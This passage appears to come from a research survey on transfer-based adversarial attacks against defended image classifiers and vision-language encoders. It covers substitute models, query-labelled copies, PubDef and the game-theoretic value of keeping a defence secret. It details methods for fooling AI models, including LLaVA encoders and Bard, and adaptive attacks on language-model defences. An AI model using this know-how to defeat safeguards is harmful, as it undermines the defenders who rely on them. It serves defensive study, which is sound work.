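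The same explanation works less well for classifiers. In the benchmark by Djilani and colleagues, the GHOST attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 in 49.4% of cases when built on an undefended source, but only 18.0% when built on a defended one. Under this explanation, the defended source should have worked well, because adversarially trained classifiers respond strongly to fewer pixels. Fenaux and colleagues also found no clear link between a defended source's robustness and how well its attacks transferred.

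### Changing only the encoder

For the question-answering systems, Wang and colleagues kept the projector and language model of the public LLaVA-1.5-7B and changed only the encoder. The attacks took 100 steps with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The table gives success rates, with direct attacks on the diagonal.

| Source encoder | CLIP target | FARE target | TeCoA target | SimCLIP target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
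| CLIP (undefended) | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Attacks transferred better between encoders trained by similar methods. Between FARE and SimCLIP, which both train without labels, transferred attacks achieved 86% to 91% of the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. Between either of these and TeCoA, which uses labels, they achieved 43% to 51%. The test sample was small, since one percentage point of success rate is only five questions if it used the study's usual 500 questions.

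All three robust encoders have the same architecture as CLIP and were trained starting from existing CLIP weights, but this can't fully explain why attacks transfer between them. Even with a perturbation limit of 16/255, attacks from CLIP itself succeeded against the robust encoders less than 1% of the time, compared with 24% to 35% for attacks from one robust encoder to another.

The low absolute rates mostly reflect how well the encoders resist direct attacks. Adversarially trained classifiers in the same study gave a similar result, with an average transfer rate of 5.8%. The study did not test transfer between different types of defence, such as from an adversarially trained classifier to a purifier.

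### The same recipe with a different seed

Neither experiment retrained the same recipe from a new random start, as a grey-box attacker normally would. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested this case on Magika, a network that Gmail used to identify the file types of attachments and send each one to a suitable malware scanner. Magika had no defence, so the experiment shows only how well a copy of an undefended classifier works.

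The copies had the same architecture as the target but different starting weights and a different order of training data. When the attacker could change ten bytes of a file, attacks computed on one copy fooled the target 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct attack. Attacking several copies at once brought the success rate close to that of the direct attack, as expected from the averaging argument for MagNet's autoencoders.

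Attacks transferred less well when a single source model had a different architecture from the target than when it had the same one. They also transferred less well when the defender changed which parts of the file the network read and kept the positions secret. The attacker could overcome this by training many copies with randomly chosen positions, and the success rate rose above 90% with up to 4,096 copies. Less exact copies can therefore still work, but the attacker may need many more of them.

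### Architecture, training data and settings

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* separates these factors more systematically by comparing 60 undefended detectors of manipulated faces, with six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each property added to the transfer rate when the other properties were held fixed.

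| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

These effects are large compared with the average transfer rates, which were 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the other attack. The most important feature for the copy to share depends on the attack. The study trained each detector only once, so it can't show how much changing the seed alone would affect transfer. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also found that attacks transferred much better between CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training settings than between networks with different architectures.

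Matching the target's architecture is not enough if the source model lacks the defence. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, PGD attacks crafted on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a direct attack on the defended model.

A matching architecture can even be a disadvantage for the attacker. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained detectors on PGD examples computed in advance on an undefended detector of the same architecture. Across three attacks, undefended sources of that architecture then succeeded 20.2% of the time, compared with 34.2% for sources of other architectures. Before this training, the matching sources had been better (85.7% compared with 68.7%). The order probably reversed because the defender had trained on examples from the same source that the attacker later used. When the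 defender used PGD examples from all five architectures, the rates were 16.1% for matching sources and 14.4% for the others.

For a purifier without trained parameters, the attacker only has to guess its settings. Lin and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence for a system that reads text in photographs. Against attacks designed to survive JPEG qualities from 60 to 95, compression at quality 20 left accuracy at 66.9%. Adding an attack designed for qualities from 10 to 95 reduced this to 57.1%. At quality 50, just outside the original range, the extra attack made almost no difference (47.9% compared with 47.1%). The attacker therefore needed only a range that included the defender's setting.

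### Knowing the type of defence, and using a public one

For purifiers, an attacker who has the classifier may need to know only the type of defence. An attacker who is unsure whether there is a purifier also loses little by assuming a strong one, since the diffusion source still fooled the undefended classifier 87.6% of the time. By contrast, in the study of 181 networks, wrongly assuming adversarial training lowered the attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10 by about 50 points. Choosing at random among the eight purifiers would not help the defender much, because the expected success rate of an attack from the diffusion source would still be 79.5%, the average across all eight.

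These rates may not carry over to other tasks. Lin and colleagues tested a faster version of the method behind DCDefense in their shopping agent, where the attacker altered one product photo to make the agent choose that product. An attack computed through the exact purifier, not just one of the same type, reduced accuracy from 87.5% to 57.5%, so the agent kept more than half of its accuracy. With JPEG compression as the defence, the same kind of attack reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3%. Lin and colleagues treat the accuracies under attack as upper bounds, since a better attack might lower them further.

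A defender who adopts a popular public encoder gives attackers an exact copy of that part of the system. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which attack images computed on public encoders made Google's Bard chatbot give wrong descriptions 22% of the time. Switching from FARE to SimCLIP would give little protection against an attack computed on FARE, lowering its success rate only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Either robust encoder would still be much safer than the original CLIP, which a direct attack fooled 35.0% of the time.

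## What a defender gains by keeping the defence secret

An attacker can build a useful copy of a defence from quite rough knowledge of it, so the defender has reason to reveal as little as possible. Researchers disagree about how far a defence should depend on secrecy. Keeping a model's parameters secret makes a large difference against attackers who can use only public models. Hiding whether the model has a defence at all matters much less, and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point in the study of 181 networks.

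### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know how a cipher works, so its design is likely to leak and hard to replace. A key is easier to protect and to change.

To apply Kerckhoffs's principle to a classifier, we have to decide what counts as the key. If the key is the set of trained parameters, Kerckhoffs's enemy is the grey-box attacker. A test with a local copy then follows the principle. A test with an oblivious attack falls short of it, because the attacker doesn't even know that the defence exists, and a white-box test exceeds it by giving the attacker the key. However, the attack on MagNet showed that trained parameters can make a poor key.

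In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) cite Kerckhoffs to support testing defences with adaptive attacks. Their attacks defeated 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time.

### The dispute over oblivious attackers

Athalye and Carlini attacked two defences from a leading computer vision conference in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). Pixel Deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. HGD cleans each image with a trained network before an ordinary classifier sees it. HGD's designers had tested it with attacks they called white-box, but acknowledged that these were oblivious in Carlini and Wagner's terms.

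Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attackers is not useful. They pointed out that many published defences already achieve it, and that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and look for a way round it. They added that even a black-box attacker may know about the defence and lack only its exact parameters.

Their white-box attacks reduced the accuracy of both defences on ImageNet to 0% while changing each pixel by at most 4/255. Against HGD, they needed only ordinary PGD, run through the cleaning network and the classifier together.

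They did not attack copies of either defence. They justified the white-box test by saying that, in their experience, defences that fail it also tend to fail against black-box attackers. MagNet and the detectors of 2017 fit this pattern, but the two kinds of attack can differ considerably in strength, as they did against DVERGE.

HGD is still used as a baseline. *MAPE* (2026), another image-cleaning defence, does better than HGD against attacks computed on two substitute networks, but this is a weak test if the attacker can include the defence in the source model.

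Some researchers, however, argue that white-box tests can overstate the threat. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) say that real attackers rarely have a model's parameters, and that defending against those who do greatly reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained model of the type they used was 85.3% accurate on clean images, compared with 96.3% for an undefended one. On ImageNet the figures were 63.0% and 80.4%. Ordinary users get the lower accuracy whether or not anyone attacks. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux and colleagues also call white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because companies guard their parameters closely.

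David Wagner, who with Carlini had recommended testing defences with copies, also co-authored *PubDef*. The paper's argument allows the attacker to know about the defence, but requires that the attacker can't get the parameters or train a substitute for them.

### PubDef's attacker

PubDef protects against someone who downloads public models, runs a known attack on one of them and sends the result to the target. This attacker can inspect every public model for the task but cannot train or fine-tune a network, perhaps because no suitable data is available or training would cost more than the attack is worth. The attacker may submit a few images but cannot query the target repeatedly to improve an attack.

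On a web page about the project, Sitawarin and colleagues accept that this is a "weaker" threat than the standard transfer attack, in which the attacker can train a source model freely. They chose it because it takes the fewest resources to carry out, so they expect it to be the most common. In slides for a talk, they compare the system to layers of Swiss cheese. Secret parameters block white-box attacks, other measures detect or disrupt repeated queries, and PubDef deals with transfer from public models.

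### How PubDef works

The defender computes adversarial examples on a few public models and trains a network to classify them correctly, along with the clean images:

minimise E[ L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ·L(f(xᵢ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label of image x, and xᵢ is the image after attack i. Each attack pairs a public source model with an attack algorithm, and the weights πᵢ add up to one. PubDef's altered images depend only on the public models, so the defender can compute them in advance instead of repeatedly recomputing them, as ordinary adversarial training requires. Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training also used examples from fixed networks, but only for part of the training.

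Sitawarin and colleagues arrived at this method by treating the problem as a game. In a small version with four public models and PGD as the attack, the defender trains four networks, each against attacks from one public model, and chooses among them at random. If both sides play as well as possible, the defender's accuracy is 73.0%. A single network trained against attacks from all four models had an accuracy between 90.4% and 96.3% against each.

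How a public source model was trained affected the defence more than its architecture did, so the defender takes one model from each of four groups: ordinary models, models adversarially trained against L∞ changes, models adversarially trained against L2 changes, and models trained to withstand image corruption. ImageNet had only three groups because suitable L2 models were hard to find.

### Accuracy against public models

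The test paired each of 24 public source models, half ordinary and half robust, with each of 11 attack algorithms. This is harder than the usual test because it includes defended source models. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under the most successful of the 264 combinations.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
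| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% | not tested | not tested |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | not tested | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

Under attack, PubDef was more accurate than the adversarially trained models by about 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean images. The paper also reports 62.3% accuracy for ImageNet under attack, using a different weighting of the attacks in training. Counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all 264 attacks, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, could only lower the accuracies under attack.

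The defence also worked against attacks that were not used to train it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% against the four training attacks and 88.6% against the best of the other 260. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Attacking four public models together did not help the attacker, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 91.7% against the best such attack.

PubDef is much weaker against other kinds of attacker. One query attack, which sends the target up to 1,000 altered versions of an image and learns from the outputs, reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to defend against queries raised PubDef's accuracy to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% of the adversarially trained model with the same noise. But the noise also reduced PubDef's accuracy on clean images to 88.9%, and its advantage there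 shrank from 10.8 points to 3.9. Sitawarin (2024), in *New Perspectives on Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Systems*, adds that known defences against queries may not work against an attacker who understands them.

### The missing test with a copy of PubDef

Sitawarin and colleagues do not report testing PubDef against an attacker who trains a separate copy of it. They acknowledge that a determined attacker with enough money could probably train a private source model, which might get past the defence. The 2024 thesis repeats the warning.

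Attacks on a local copy of PubDef would almost certainly fool the copy, because PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0% when the attacker has its parameters. It is less clear whether the resulting images would also fool the original.

One PubDef experiment suggests that attacks made on a copy of the defence might transfer well to it. When the defender left one group of public models out of training, the most successful attack always came from that group. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.4% without the ordinary models, to 60.1% without the L2 models and to 56.9% without the corruption-resistant ones. A copy of PubDef would also be a source that the defender had not trained against. The DVERGE results support this too, since copies of that defence were much better sources of attacks than undefended models. However, Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks did not transfer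 well between two networks trained by their related method, although they gave no figures.

The defender could add a copy of PubDef to the training sources, but an attacker who learned of this could copy the new version. Repeating the process would make PubDef more like ordinary adversarial training and might bring back the loss of clean accuracy.

Copying PubDef would also take fairly little compute. If one pass of adversarial training over the data takes time T, PubDef takes about 16T to prepare its examples and 0.2T for each training pass. Fifty passes would therefore take about 26T in total, compared with 50T for adversarial training. An attacker with the published code and suitable data would also benefit from this saving.

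### Keeping quiet about whether a model has a defence

A defender could also hide whether the model has a defence in the first place. Fenaux and colleagues used their transfer results to estimate how much this is worth. In their game, the defender deploys either an undefended model or a defended one, and the attacker chooses between an undefended and a defended source model. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. For the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet, the payoffs are:

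| Attacker's source | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

The attacker does best by matching the defender's choice of a defended or undefended model. If the defender always deployed a defended model, the attacker would always use a defended source and cause an error rate of 36.41. But attacks made from a defended source cause fewer errors on an undefended model, so the defender can gain by sometimes deploying one, as long as the attacker doesn't know when.

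Suppose the defender deploys an undefended model with probability q. The best q makes both sources equally good for the attacker, because otherwise the attacker would simply use the better one:

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

23.32q = 6.40(1 − q)

q = 6.40 / 29.72 ≈ 0.215

Substituting q into either side of the first equation gives an error rate of 36.07%. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses the undefended source with a probability of about 5%. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing strategy alone.

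If the defender has to announce the choice first, the game becomes a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves and the other responds. The attacker matches whatever the defender announces, so the defender chooses the defended model and accepts 36.41%, which is 0.34 points worse for the defender than keeping the choice secret.

On CIFAR-10, the defender loses nothing by being open under the same attack. The defended model has a lower error rate than the undefended model whichever source the attacker uses (15.68% compared with 85.55% when the source is undefended, and 29.47% compared with 29.82% when it is defended), so the defender has no reason to switch between the two models.

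Keeping the defence secret helped the defender in 11 of 18 cases, covering nine attacks on each of two datasets. The largest gain was 1.04 points, for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. These figures assume that the attacker can use only one attack. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender gained 0.18 points from secrecy on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

### What the game leaves out

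The payoffs include mistakes made without any attack. On ImageNet, the undefended models misclassify 24.22% of clean images and the defended ones 28.34%. If we subtract these errors, a defended source adds 10.62 points to the undefended targets' error and 8.07 points to the defended targets' error. The defended model is then the better choice against both sources, and the defender gains nothing from secrecy. The 0.34 points therefore depend on the undefended models being more accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, subtracting clean errors from the AutoAttack result reduces the largest loss due to openness from 1.04 points to about 0.27.

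The game also assumes that every image is an attack. If only some are, the undefended models' better clean accuracy matters more. With the same ImageNet figures and all errors counted equally, a defender who announces the choice would make fewer mistakes without a defence if attacks made up less than about 16% of images. The share is probably far lower for most systems, but one successful attack may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

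In the open version of the game, the defender must announce one fixed choice. A defender could instead publish the probability q and keep only the outcome of each random draw secret. The attacker would still get 36.07 from either source, so the defender would lose nothing by publishing q. The draw would then act as the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, the only part of the strategy that has to stay secret.

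A defender who chooses at random may, however, use a model with no defence. If the defender draws once and keeps the same model, the chance of this is about one in five, and an attacker who correctly guesses that the model is undefended causes an error rate of 58.16%. If the defender draws again for each image, an attacker who can submit the same image several times will probably reach the undefended model before long.

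The estimate is also not precise to two decimal places. The 0.34-point difference, averaged over 17 defended and 68 undefended targets, is 17 of the 5,000 test images.

In the game, the attacker can learn only whether the target has a defence. No attacker knows the particular defence and trains a copy of it, so the game can't be used to measure how much publishing the defence's full details would hurt the defender. Fenaux and colleagues think that mixing several very different defences might help a defender more than mixing a defended model with an undefended one.

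Access to a defended source model helped the attacker much more (12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet) than knowing whether the target was defended. A defender would therefore gain more by keeping defended source models from attackers than by hiding whether the target is defended. But keeping those models from attackers is hardly possible for common image tasks, because anyone can download defended models from RobustBench.

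### What an attacker needs to build a copy

For a less common task, the attacker may have to train the source model, which takes a recipe, enough computing power and suitable data. Researchers usually publish the recipe, often with code. Data may be harder to find, especially for tasks such as fraud detection, but the attacker doesn't need the defender's own data, and Demontis and colleagues found that far less data is sometimes enough.

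An attacker can also use the target to label training data. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), demonstrated this on MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on MNIST images they had uploaded. The service returned only the predicted class of each image. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, labelled them using the service, and trained a substitute network on the results. They then made a new image from each existing one by moving it a small step in a direction to which the substitute was sensitive, labelled the new images the same way, and retrained the substitute. After six rounds they had 6,400 labelled images.

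An inaccurate substitute can still be a useful source model. The substitute was only 67.0% accurate on normal test digits, compared with about 95% for the target, but 78.7% of the adversarial examples computed on it fooled the target, with a large change of 0.3 per pixel. Starting from 150 MNIST test images instead of the drawings raised the success rate to 84.2%.

Papernot and colleagues' figures give some reason to doubt their conclusion that the substitute's architecture has little effect. In a test with a target they had trained themselves, the attack's success rate at a change of 0.4 per pixel ranged from 43% to 76% across nine substitute architectures, and the substitute with the target's own architecture did best.

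This method copies the target's answers but does not by itself reproduce a defence. Papernot and colleagues presented this as an advantage, because a defence that hides the target's gradients does not hide those of an undefended substitute. An attacker who knows how the defence is built can also train a defended network on the labels the target assigns. Sitawarin and colleagues mention using the target's labels as one way an attacker could build a private source model against PubDef.

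A defender can make attacks that rely on queries harder by limiting queries or watching for unusual ones. Returning only the predicted class is not enough, since MetaMind did that and was still attacked successfully. In malware detection or authentication, a single failed attempt may expose the attacker, which makes thousands of queries risky. These measures don't protect a model that runs on users' devices, where an attacker may be able to extract the parameters and mount a white-box attack. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore recommend PubDef only where the defender can keep the parameters secret.
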